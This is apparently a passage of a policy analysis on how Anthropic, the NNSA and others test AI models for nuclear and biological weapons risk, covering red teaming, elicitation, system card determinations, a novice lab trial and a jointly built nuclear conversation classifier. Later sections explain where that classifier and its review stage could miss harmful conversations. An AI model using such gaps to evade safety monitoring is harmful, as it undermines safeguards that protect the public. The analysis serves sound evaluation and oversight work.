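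That last cut shows how harmless pieces combine. Everything on the list had been openly available. The department presumably withheld the list because the selection would show a reader which publications matter, and a chatbot can make such a selection for anyone who asks. The reviewers may have been overcautious, however. The archive thinks they cut some facts from the 1969 report that the department had already released in the 1967 one, and has appealed.

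The designers, Dobson and Selden, also recorded hints they picked up inside the laboratory. Once, someone hurried around the office collecting seminar notices that had apparently gone out before anyone declassified them. From the commotion, they inferred that the seminar's subject was important to the laboratory. They observed that such hints were meaningful only because they came from people who knew about weapons. The NNSA has the same difficulty when it responds to a developer, because if its staff react differently to one answer than to the others, they reveal something about that answer to the company.

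#### What the experiment implies about uplift

Livermore had only one group of designers, who worked without AI, so the experiment provides a baseline but does not measure uplift. The baseline is high for people like Dobson and Selden, who reached a credible design with the literature of the 1960s. A chatbot could save such people time or improve their numbers, but it would not give them an ability they lacked.

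Very few people have Dobson and Selden's ability in physics. When someone asked during the briefings whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experiment therefore gives no baseline for a chemistry graduate or an engineer, who might gain much more from a model.

The experiment also had features that could shift the baseline in either direction. The designers had a first-rate laboratory running calculations for them, which a small country might struggle to match. But their helpers answered only what they were asked. Dobson and colleagues compared them to a New Englander who, when asked whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is facing the wrong way. The designers felt that "a major part of the problem was to come up with the right questions." Early on, they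 also put off some requests for fear of looking foolish.

A chatbot differs from Livermore's support staff in two ways. It will often point out that a user's approach is wrong without being asked, and few people are embarrassed to ask it basic questions. If a modern model knew as much as the staff used to help the designers, it might be more useful than they were.

An NNSA laboratory could repeat Livermore's experiment with two matched groups, give only one of them a model, and have cleared experts judge the designs without knowing which group produced them. This would measure how much the model helps with weapon design. Anthropic's accounts of the NNSA's work describe red teaming, which is quicker and needs fewer people but has no control group. Like the original experiment, the two-group version would not cover producing nuclear material or building the bomb.

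### What Anthropic has reported about nuclear testing

Anthropic has said little publicly about testing its models for nuclear risk, and its statements have become shorter. In its May 2025 system card, the company left this testing to the NNSA, and it has not explained what the agency's high-level metrics measured. These metrics might be success rates by broad topic, which would let Anthropic compare two models without learning which answers were dangerous.

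By August 2025 the NNSA had given Anthropic more specific information, a list of nuclear risk indicators written at a classification level the company's staff were allowed to see. The list helped Anthropic spot worrying conversations. Outsiders could not learn from it how well Claude had done on the classified questions, and Anthropic may not have been able to either.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, still had a section on radiological and nuclear risks. It starts on the same page as the sections on chemical risks and biological evaluations, so it must be shorter than a page, while the biological results take up about ten. The contents list mentions CAISI for its work on biology and cyberattacks but does not mention the NNSA.

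In the same card, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross CBRN-4, the higher of the two thresholds it then used for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Taken literally, that determination covers nuclear weapons, so if Anthropic was still running no nuclear tests of its own, the nuclear part must have rested on the NNSA's unpublished findings or on general reasoning about the model. Anthropic also warned that parts of the threshold had "fundamental epistemic uncertainty" and that the model was scoring high on the early proxies the company used to rule thresholds out.

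Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, no longer included nuclear risk in its summary of evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The summary listed chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, meaning the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, has no nuclear heading. The company treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and determined that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold.

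Anthropic may have left nuclear weapons out only because it organises this part of the card around its policy, whose weapons thresholds no longer mention them. The NNSA could still be testing every major Claude model and reporting privately, or it could have stopped testing during the company's dispute with the administration. The contents list doesn't include the NNSA, though UK AISI appears twice. But Anthropic uses that list to credit testers who shared their results, and an agency with classified results might not qualify.

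According to the July card, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was no more dangerous in chemistry and biology than an existing model, Claude Mythos 5, so it used only automated tests and skipped expert red teaming and trials with human participants. A cleared programme with only a handful of qualified people would also have good reason to test weaker models less and concentrate on the strongest. Outsiders would then need to know which model the NNSA last tested, which Anthropic has not disclosed since 2024.

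### Whether chatbots matter to nuclear proliferation

Some people who know the field doubt that such reviews are worth doing. The politics and history blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2025) discussed a WIRED article about nuclear weapons and Claude in an October 2025 post, which collected chatbots' attempts to draw famous bombs. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein had generated some of the drawings that August and found them garbled. Google's Gemini came closest on one historical bomb, but he thought it deserved an F for another. The blogger was puzzled that the results were so bad, given that Wikipedia has generally accurate diagrams.

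These drawings are amusing but weak evidence about weapons risk. Drawing a labelled diagram is a different skill from reasoning through a design in text, and models have improved a great deal since August 2025. Wellerstein could also mark the models only against the public record. The blogger made a better point in noting that the WIRED article gave neither the prompts nor any account of how Claude was trained, so readers cannot judge how hard anyone tried to make the model give dangerous answers.

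A more serious objection is that the physics is old. The Nth Country designers needed no secret information, and what was in the library in 1967 is presumably easier to find now. This is a strong argument against expecting a chatbot to give trained physicists a new ability. It is weaker for people with less training, and it doesn't address speed. A model that turned three person-years of work into three months would matter to a government trying to stop a weapons programme in time. The Energy Department has not released the bibliography, evidently because it believes that knowing which public sources to trust still has value.

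The sceptics' best argument is that a chatbot's advice cannot supply fissile material. Even a builder with a perfect design cannot make a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The National Security Archive calls access to that material the most significant barrier to proliferation, even though its 2025 publication is devoted to weapon design. Livermore reached a similar view in its own cost estimate, where producing the plutonium was the major expense and the plants needed several hundred staff.

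The barrier is much lower for some actors than for others, though. A state with a large civilian nuclear industry may already have most of what it needs, and a group that stole material would still have to design and build a weapon. Selden, who later made a career in weapons work, said after the attacks of September 11, 2001 that a terrorist group could do it if it had real technical skill and a lot of resources. If lack of material holds most programmes back, reviewers should spend much of their time testing whether a model helps someone produce, buy or divert it. The NNSA works to prevent this, so it is well placed to judge.

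A model with enough skill in physics could work out nuclear secrets without having seen classified documents. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden did this in the Nth Country Experiment, and their results were classified as Secret-Restricted Data. A review that finds no secrets in Claude's answers can therefore be informative even if Claude has never seen classified documents.

How strong that reply is depends on the model's skill. Claude 3 Sonnet, which NNSA staff tested in 2024, was probably too weak a reasoner to rediscover much, so even a completely clean result would be weak evidence about newer models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was again better than its predecessor at mathematical and scientific reasoning.

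A developer can't be sure that its training data contains no classified nuclear information. Anthropic's web crawler collects public pages, and publication alone doesn't declassify nuclear information. A crawler could pick up a leaked detail or a correct guess without anyone at the company recognising it. A cleared reviewer might recognise it if the model repeated it in an answer.

Given these arguments, the sceptics' view of the size of the risk is reasonable. A chatbot's help with design would probably solve only a small part of the problem for most people trying to build a nuclear weapon. The sceptics' case against testing is weaker, because any estimate of the risk depends on things that only cleared people can check, such as how close a model comes to secrets it was never given.

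### Getting the model's best answer

A clearance lets reviewers check a model's answers against classified knowledge, but they also need to know how to get a model to show everything it can do, which AI researchers call *elicitation*. If a cleared physicist asks a hundred questions and the model answers all of them badly, the model may be incapable or the physicist may have asked in the wrong way, so poor elicitation tends to make a model look safer than it is.

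In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic called getting the most scientific help out of a model "a challenging and error-prone process" even for researchers with long experience of such models. The company had seen large effects from details that a newcomer might overlook. On one AI research task, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well when Anthropic replaced its standard *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, with an experimental one. Different snapshots of the model were also better at different subjects, so Anthropic used the highest score any of them achieved.

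Short tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests. The company then gave each model a harmless 24-hour protein-design project with a $10,000 budget and asked for 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 made two attempts and produced 17 unranked designs in the first and none in the second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a reviewer who only asks questions could misjudge what a model would contribute over the months of a real weapons effort.

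Cleared reviewers can close part of this gap without revealing classified information if developers train them on ordinary engineering problems that need the same kind of reasoning. Developers can also supply the scaffold, settings and prompting methods that worked best on those problems. If the model does well on the ordinary problems and badly on the classified ones, the reviewers have some reason to trust the poor classified result. If it does badly on both, they should suspect their own technique before they conclude that the model lacks the capability.

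## What cleared reviewers add to open testing of biological risk

Most biology is published and unclassified, so a biologist without a security clearance can check much of a model's output in their field, more than an uncleared nuclear physicist can in theirs. To check a model's instructions for growing a virus, the biologist can look up the method, ask a colleague who has used it, or try it in a laboratory on a harmless virus.

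Harmless viruses are useful because working with them takes many of the same skills as working with dangerous ones. Much of the difficulty in laboratory biology is practical, since cells die for reasons that written methods don't mention, and people learn to keep them alive through practice. Scientists call this kind of skill *tacit knowledge*. An evaluator needs a laboratory and volunteers to measure how much a model helps with it, and a security clearance makes no difference.

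Steph Guerra, a biosecurity researcher who built up the US government's ability to evaluate AI models while at NIST, described three dangers in an interview for the research institute RAND (2026). A model might help someone acquire a biological weapon, get around controls on dangerous materials, or design an agent that does not exist in nature. Open evaluators have at least partial tests for all three. The remaining secrets mostly concern who might try to build a weapon, what went wrong in earlier programmes, and which agents and steps governments worry about most.

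### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best open evidence on beginners comes from a randomized trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without language models. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so they could not block useful answers.

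Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless one. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and trained them in safety but not in using the equipment. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included items they did not need. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

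The trial's main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only nine successes, the trial could not measure a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the language-model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to about 2.6 times it. The result is good evidence against a very large effect within eight weeks, but only weak evidence that the models made no difference.

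The language-model group tended to do better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

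The participants' conversations help explain why models that beat experts on written tests gave so little practical help. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells. But for a task that required particular pieces of DNA, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner had little chance of noticing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests participants needed to see the work done.

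The trial is most relevant to CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for models that can help people who have basic training make known weapons. It is a reason to doubt any CB-1 finding based only on written tests. It does not establish whether current models cross the threshold, because they are a year newer and a determined person could keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

Hong and colleagues did not need secret information to run the trial. Cleared reviewers could have helped them choose the tasks, because governments may know which steps stopped real weapons programmes. Growing a harmless virus in a dish is far from producing a weapon. If most programmes failed at a later stage, the trial measured help with a step that matters less.

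### Written tests and what they can still show

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on questions that a computer can mark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed developers' published reports and found that such question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety produced one of the most common sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of multiple-choice questions with images.

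Human experts average about 22% on this test. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a score of 56% for Mythos 5. When models scored below the experts, developers could use the test to help argue that a model was not dangerous. They no longer can, and the laboratory trial showed that good scores do not translate directly into help for beginners. The test is still useful for comparing models.

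Tests also become less useful over time because their questions end up in training data. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, learning the test instead of the subject. For that reason, Scale and the Commerce Department's testing centre kept the questions in DualChem, their joint chemistry test, private. The best models answered about 67% of them correctly. Models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous, which a test of knowledge alone would have missed.

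Anthropic avoided the same problem by working with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company with unpublished data. In both cases, ordinary confidentiality was enough to keep the models from seeing the questions before the test.

Some tests are too sensitive to share even among evaluators, because the questions would reveal which problems a weapon builder has to solve. A contract can limit such a test to a few trusted people. But if a government bases its questions on classified threat assessments, it can't lawfully give them to an uncleared company, so cleared reviewers have to run the test.

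### Anthropic's finding for Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only vetted partners can use it. Anthropic treated the underlying model as having reached CB-1, but judged that it had not reached CB-2, the level at which a model could substitute for world-leading specialists in developing novel weapons.

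Anthropic reached the CB-1 finding almost by default. It had not ruled out CB-1 for earlier models, and its tests produced no compelling evidence for ruling it out for a stronger one. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks developed with SecureBio and the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science. Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. The model scored below both levels of concern on a test of whether it could design DNA that gets past manufacturers' screening.

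The score of 0.77 was slightly lower than those of some earlier models. Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers that left out small steps the marking scheme gives points for, rather than to a loss of capability. That is probably right, but it depends on whether a user could easily fill in the missing steps, which experienced virologists can judge without a security clearance.

An error in the CB-1 finding would also do little harm, because Anthropic was already applying the protections that CB-1 requires. The CB-2 finding was harder to reach, and the company based it mainly on exercises with people and two tests built with Dyno.

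| Exercise | Who or what took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack-planning trial | Five teams of three, all using the model | Moderate to high reported help at most stages, but every plan had a critical gap |
| Chemical trial | Seven chemists with the model, three with internet only | Moderate help, and more than the internet alone gave |
| Crop-protection exercise | Six pairs of a biologist and an AI specialist, all using the model | Two of three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs |
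| RNA prediction and design | Eight runs of the model, compared with 57 people | Above the 75th percentile of people in design and the 90th in prediction |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble | Eight runs of each model in each condition | Best of the Claude models tested, with no human comparison |

Anthropic called the crop-protection exercise the strongest single sign of CB-2 ability. The pairs had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease, and expert graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This is good evidence that the model speeds up trained biologists, but weaker evidence that it replaces specialists. Every pair had the model, so the time saved was estimated rather than measured, and nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. Six pairs are also too few to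 show that the specialists' lead had disappeared.

Anthropic concluded that the model fell short because it rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new, although it combined published work well, and because it showed poor strategic judgement. For instance, it carried out plans with flaws it had already detected. The company expected better tools and prompts to reduce some of the model's other faults, such as invented citations, but did not predict the same for these two weaknesses.

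Both weaknesses are matters of opinion among small panels, and a different panel might have decided that Mythos 5 crosses the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model "does not cross" it, but acknowledged that the judgement was much less clear than for previous models and placed Mythos 5 "near the border". It also wrote that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

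#### Who tested the model and who decided

Outside organisations supplied much of the evidence. Deloitte ran a red team of biological defence specialists, Frontier Design contributed the crop-protection exercise, and Dyno scored the RNA and virus-shell tests. Anthropic's own experts drew on these results in writing up the findings, and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination.

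Anthropic names no government body in the chemical and biological part of the card, though it credits UK AISI elsewhere for testing the model's hacking abilities and alignment. Since it names a government tester in those two fields, it probably would have named one here if it could. Anthropic's agreement with the Commerce Department allows classified testing, so a classified review could have taken place without being credited. But nothing in the card suggests that a government confirmed the biological finding.

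### The same finding for later models

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July, Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, placing each at CB-1 and below CB-2. It said it held this judgement "with some uncertainty" for Mythos 5.1.

The case that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2 rested largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, the two models differed only modestly across its tests, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This comparison was a sensible way to save effort, but if Anthropic was too lenient with Mythos 5.1, it was probably too lenient with Opus 5.5 as well. A cleared review of Mythos 5.1 would therefore help to confirm or correct the finding for Opus 5.5.

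Opus 5 and Fable 5 also had different safeguards, despite receiving the same determination. Opus 5 kept the protections of the older Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 had stricter classifiers for biology. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi asked why Fable 5 needed them if Opus 5, which looked marginally better at virology, did not. Anthropic said the reason was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks. That may justify the difference, but readers could not have guessed it from the determinations. Opus 5.5 has the stricter classifiers.

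Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the external testers. METR (2026) reports that it had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to study how far Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research. It did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and its work does not support the biological finding. Frontier Design took part in the June biology work, so it is the more likely source of outside evidence on biology.

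Anthropic again mentions no government review in its summary of the biological finding for Opus 5.5. The outside testing it describes there as consistent with its conclusions was about AI research.

### OpenAI's comparable determination

OpenAI reached a similar finding for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model it developed by further training the general-purpose GPT-5.5. OpenAI rated the model High, the level for helping novices with known threats, but not Critical, the level that covers novel threats. This is roughly equivalent to reaching CB-1 but not CB-2, except that Critical also has a separate route for models that work without human involvement.

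The company worked with industry experts on benchmarks that measured usefulness to scientists in areas such as medicinal chemistry and laboratory protocols. The model did better than GPT-5.5 at beneficial biology. Skills that help a drug researcher could also help someone who intends harm. The High level is broad enough that a model can improve noticeably at biology and keep the same published determination.

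OpenAI's testing agreement with the Commerce Department's centre would let government experts review a model like GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but it is not evidence that they did. This leaves OpenAI's readers in much the same position as Anthropic's.

### Where classified knowledge could strengthen a finding

Anthropic's definition of CB-2 includes the claim that scarce expertise is currently the main barrier to novel chemical and biological weapons. The company's testers take that as given and measure whether the model can supply the expertise. But a programme might fail for other reasons, such as a shortage of equipment or a quarrel among its leaders.

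Scholars have studied public cases such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to make biological weapons before it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Governments also hold intelligence on programmes that historians have not been able to study. If that intelligence shows that teams with excellent scientists failed anyway, a model that replaces a scientist is less dangerous than the threshold implies, and developers should test for something else.

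In the attack-planning trial, teams reported that the model helped most with delivering an agent and least with obtaining and producing it. Civilian biologists know a great deal about growing organisms, but few have had a reason to study how to deliver them as a weapon, so the open reviewers were probably least sure of their marks on delivery. Deloitte's biological defence specialists may have supplied some of the missing expertise. A cleared specialist with access to government records could add more by checking whether the advice was correct or only sounded convincing.

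All five teams also chose the same broad class of agent. They may have chosen well, or the model may have led them all to the same poor choice. Someone who knows the government's classified threat assessments would be better able to tell which. The answer would affect how much weight to give the teams' own reports of how much the model helped.

Anthropic also said it did not believe that sophisticated states were prioritising attempts to get at Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model's weights. It accepted that such a state could have a significant chance of succeeding. Assessing the claim about states' priorities takes intelligence about those states and hardly any biology. A company can watch its own network for intruders, but it has few ways of learning what a foreign government has decided to steal. An intelligence agency might know, so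 its view would be more useful here than another round of biology questions.

According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, published on September 10, Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Legitimate research and weapons research can look alike in a conversation, but officials may know something about a scientist's employer that the company does not, such as a link to a military programme.

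However, a clearance would not solve the most basic problem with the CB-2 finding, which is that Anthropic could not test whether its model's biological designs would work. Biologists have nothing as reliable as the nuclear laboratories' codes for predicting what a new organism would do in the human body.

A government laboratory could in principle make the organism and test it, but that would create the danger that reviewers want to prevent. The Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, also bans the development of such weapons. Cleared reviewers can compare a new design with what governments know about old ones, but beyond that they would be estimating, as Anthropic's reviewers were.

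### What is public about US government testing

The US government has at least some of the people it needs for this work. The Commerce Department's centre chairs a taskforce that includes national laboratories that have long worked on biodefence, and Anthropic said the centre tested Claude Opus 4.6 for biological risk.

None of this shows whether testers compared a model's answers with classified threat assessments, or what they concluded about Mythos 5 or Opus 5.5. A credit in a system card can cover anything from a set of open multiple-choice questions to a serious attempt to plan an attack. In biology, a fully unclassified government test can still be informative, so a government's involvement doesn't show that a test was secret.

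Scale built and ran the DualChem test, but Fenkell told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results itself and make the policy decisions. Companies and officials could divide the work the same way for biology, with a company running a large open test and a few cleared officials deciding which failures matter.

### Whether a clearance adds less than in nuclear review

A security clearance helps much less in marking a model's answers on biology than on nuclear weapons, especially for CB-1, which concerns known weapons and beginners. A government would get better evidence on CB-1 by funding a repeat of the Hong trial with current models and more participants than by classifying a new set of questions.

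Biology and the nuclear field differ less on questions about delivery, past programmes and the intentions of states. The relevant records are equally secret in both fields, and hiring more virologists would not give a company access to them. These questions matter more for CB-2 than for CB-1, because the teams that might develop a novel weapon are likely to be well resourced and may work for a state.

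A clearance could also be valuable because mistakes in assessing biological risk may do more harm than mistakes in assessing nuclear risk. Biological weapons require no material as hard to obtain as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so knowledge and skill account for more of the difficulty of making them, and a model that supplied both would remove more of that difficulty. A small correction to a biological finding could therefore prevent more harm than a large correction to a nuclear one. This is a reason to add cleared review to open testing, but a poor reason to replace open testing with it.

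Cleared biological review should also be easier to arrange. Since most of the science is unclassified, officials can often read transcripts from a company's own trials without moving the model onto a classified computer. They can also explain more of what they find, because they can often cite a published paper that shows why an answer was wrong. If the reason for their concern is secret, they can still ask the company to test a particular step more thoroughly, though the company will learn from the request that the step matters.

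## How classified findings became a nuclear classifier

The NNSA's reviewers can rarely cite a published paper to explain a concern about a model's answer, though officials reviewing biological risks often can. After a year of red teaming Claude, the NNSA had findings that Anthropic's engineers needed but weren't allowed to read in full, so the two organizations built a classifier together, which Anthropic announced in August 2025.

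### From findings to indicators

NNSA staff used what they learned from red teaming to write a list of *risk indicators*, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's staff were allowed to read the list, but the company has not published it or said whether it was fully unclassified.

An engineer can use an indicator to know what to look for without being told why it matters. Similarly, a customs officer enforcing export controls can stop a shipment because a part is on a list, without knowing what the part would do in a weapon. To build a classifier, an engineer only has to know which kinds of questions are warning signs, not the correct answers to them.

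Describing a question that is worrying only because of a classified fact would hint at that fact, so the NNSA presumably left such questions off the list. The classifier is therefore probably better at catching conversations that a well-informed outsider would find suspicious than at catching ones that only a cleared reviewer would recognise as dangerous.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that screens conversations as they happen, much like an email spam filter. The company has not explained how it did this. It could have given the list to a language model as written instructions, which would be easier to update if the NNSA changed its list, or trained a model on labelled examples. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for training as well as testing, which suggests the second method.

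Red teaming began in April 2024, and the joint work on safeguards began about a year later. The two sides probably went from the list to a working classifier in roughly four months.

### Testing without secrets or private conversations

The NNSA and Anthropic used *synthetic* prompts, invented for the test, instead of real attempts to get help with a weapon. Real attempts would have made the most realistic test, but the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. The NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. The total was more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

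Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether each prompt's score matched its expected label of harmful or benign. The company then used the agency's feedback to refine the classifier and repeated the cycle.

Like any reaction from the NNSA, that feedback could give clues about what is secret. But a one-word label reveals much less than an explanation would, and the agency could choose test examples that avoided the most sensitive subjects.

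This precaution also hides gaps in the classifier. If the NNSA left a subject off the list because it was secret, the agency would also have left it out of the examples, so no test prompt would have shown that the classifier missed it. Cleared staff could look for such gaps by running classified prompts through a copy of the classifier on their own accredited computers, then tell Anthropic only what share it caught. Anthropic does not mention such a test in its account.

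When engineers repeatedly adjust a classifier after seeing its mistakes, it tends to do better on the prompts they used, and on others like them, than on new ones. Anthropic did not say whether its published results came from prompts it had set aside until the adjustments were finished.

### What the test results imply

In the test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Axios first reported that the classifier had mislabelled benign conversations as harmful, but later corrected its story to say that the classifier had labelled 5.2% of the harmful ones as benign.

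Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful and benign prompts, but its percentages are enough to estimate the mix. The calculations from here on use the company's figures and are not its own. Since the classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, every error was a harmful prompt that it missed. Those misses made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so the harmful share was:

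0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the test prompts were therefore harmful. A set of 300 would contain about 219 harmful prompts and 81 benign ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

The overall accuracy figure, which Anthropic rounded to 96% at the top of its announcement, is the least useful of the three because it depends on the test's mix of harmful and benign prompts. A classifier that called every prompt harmful would have scored 73% on the same test. On real traffic, where almost every prompt is benign, a classifier that never flagged anything would be more than 99% accurate but miss every harmful prompt.

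The detection rate is more informative. With about 219 harmful prompts, statistical uncertainty alone would allow a true miss rate of about 3% to 9% on prompts of the same kind, which is good for a first version. Misses probably aren't independent, because a person whose wording gets past the classifier once is likely to keep using similar wording. If they were independent, someone who asked for help in two separate conversations would go undetected in both only about once in 370 attempts.

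#### Why zero false positives is weaker than it sounds

A *false positive* is a benign conversation that the classifier flags as harmful. There were none among 81 benign prompts, but the true rate could still be above zero. By a common rule of thumb, when a test produces no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of trials, or about 3.7% here. A classifier with a 3.7% false positive rate would handle 81 benign prompts without a mistake about one time in twenty.

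A false-positive rate of a few percent would matter a great deal in deployment because real weapons queries are so rare. Nobody has published how rare they are, but suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful. The classifier would probably catch that one, but with a false-positive rate of 1% it would also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations. The table repeats this calculation for other false-positive rates and shows how large a test would need to be to rule out a higher rate.

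| False-positive rate | False alarms for each harmful conversation | Benign prompts, all passed correctly, that would rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 3,700 | 81 |
| 1% | About 1,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 10 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | About 1 | 300,000 |

These numbers are pessimistic in that they apply a single error rate to all conversations. Most people use Claude for tasks like coding and writing emails, which a nuclear classifier should almost never flag. If one conversation in 1,000 touches on nuclear subjects, 100,000 conversations include about 100 nuclear ones, and even at the 3.7% limit the classifier would wrongly flag only about four of them. Human reviewers could easily handle that, provided the classifier made almost no mistakes on the other conversations. Anthropic did not say whether its benign prompts covered non-nuclear subjects.

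Anthropic wrote that its result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning." A test with about 81 benign prompts is too small to support that.

A larger test with ordinary questions would be cheap, and most of the work would not need cleared staff. Lecturers in nuclear engineering, hospital physicists and arms-control researchers could supply thousands of questions from their own work, and a commercial evaluator could run them. The NNSA would only have to review any that seemed doubtful. If the classifier flagged none of 3,000 such questions, the upper limit on its false-positive rate would fall from 3.7% to 0.1%.

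### Performance on real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its safeguards. The classifier can catch harmful conversations only in the traffic it monitors, and Anthropic did not say what percentage that was. If the classifier monitored a random tenth of conversations, for example, it would catch fewer than a tenth of the harmful ones, however well it did in testing. Anthropic also did not say whether a flag blocked Claude's answer or only sent the conversation for review.

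Real conversations were more varied than the synthetic ones, and the classifier produced false positives once people used it. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Someone following the news may ask about enrichment, warheads and bombing in a single conversation, and a list that separates weapons development from energy, medicine and policy may not have covered that combination.

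A second stage, which Anthropic calls *hierarchical summarization*, corrected these mistakes by reviewing several flagged conversations together. One person's question about an enrichment plant may look odd, but it makes more sense alongside many similar questions from the same week. With that context, the system correctly identified the conversations as harmless discussion of current events.

A second stage could make even a fairly inaccurate classifier workable. If that stage cleared 99% of false alarms, only ten of every 1,000 would remain. But it can also clear a dangerous conversation, especially during a crisis, when a weapon builder's questions would be surrounded by thousands of innocent ones. If it wrongly dismissed one in ten true detections, the whole system would catch about 85% of harmful conversations instead of 95%. Anthropic gave no error rates for this stage.

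The best evidence from deployment came by accident. Anthropic's red teamers were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts, unaware that the classifier was active, and it flagged their prompts as potentially harmful. Because they weren't trying to test the classifier, they had no reason to choose wording it was likely to flag. But Anthropic did not report how many prompts they sent or how many the classifier missed, so the tests don't provide a detection rate. The red teamers may also think about nuclear misuse much like their colleagues who built the classifier.

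Anthropic concluded that the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic. The company can count false alarms by reviewing flagged conversations, but the harmful conversations that the classifier misses are hard to count. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 5.2% of those, reviewers would have to read about two million unflagged conversations to find one miss. Planting test prompts in live traffic, as the red teamers did unintentionally, is a far more practical way to measure misses. Cleared staff could write some of these prompts, as long as the prompts contained nothing secret.

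Anthropic described its August 2025 figures for the nuclear classifier as preliminary. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 doesn't appear to update them, since the contents list has no entry for the classifier. Anthropic says in the card that it uses real-time classifiers as part of its protections against chemical and biological weapons. It could also be running the nuclear classifier, on more traffic than before, without reporting on it.

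### What the NNSA confirmed

The NNSA confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the right labels on synthetic prompts. The agency's knowledge of weapons makes this confirmation valuable, because an uncleared evaluator might mistake a dangerous question for a harmless one and mark the classifier wrong for flagging it.

The nuclear weapons agency's confirmation did not cover real traffic. The claims about deployment are Anthropic's alone, and the company used synthetic prompts partly because it has a duty to protect user data. A reader who sees that Anthropic "co-developed" the classifier with the agency might assume that the agency has vouched for the whole system.

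The test results also don't measure what Claude can do. The classifier could detect 94.8% of weapons queries whether the model behind it answered every query correctly or had nothing useful to say. The NNSA's red teaming is relevant to what Claude can do, but the classifier's scores can't establish whether a model is above or below a capability threshold.

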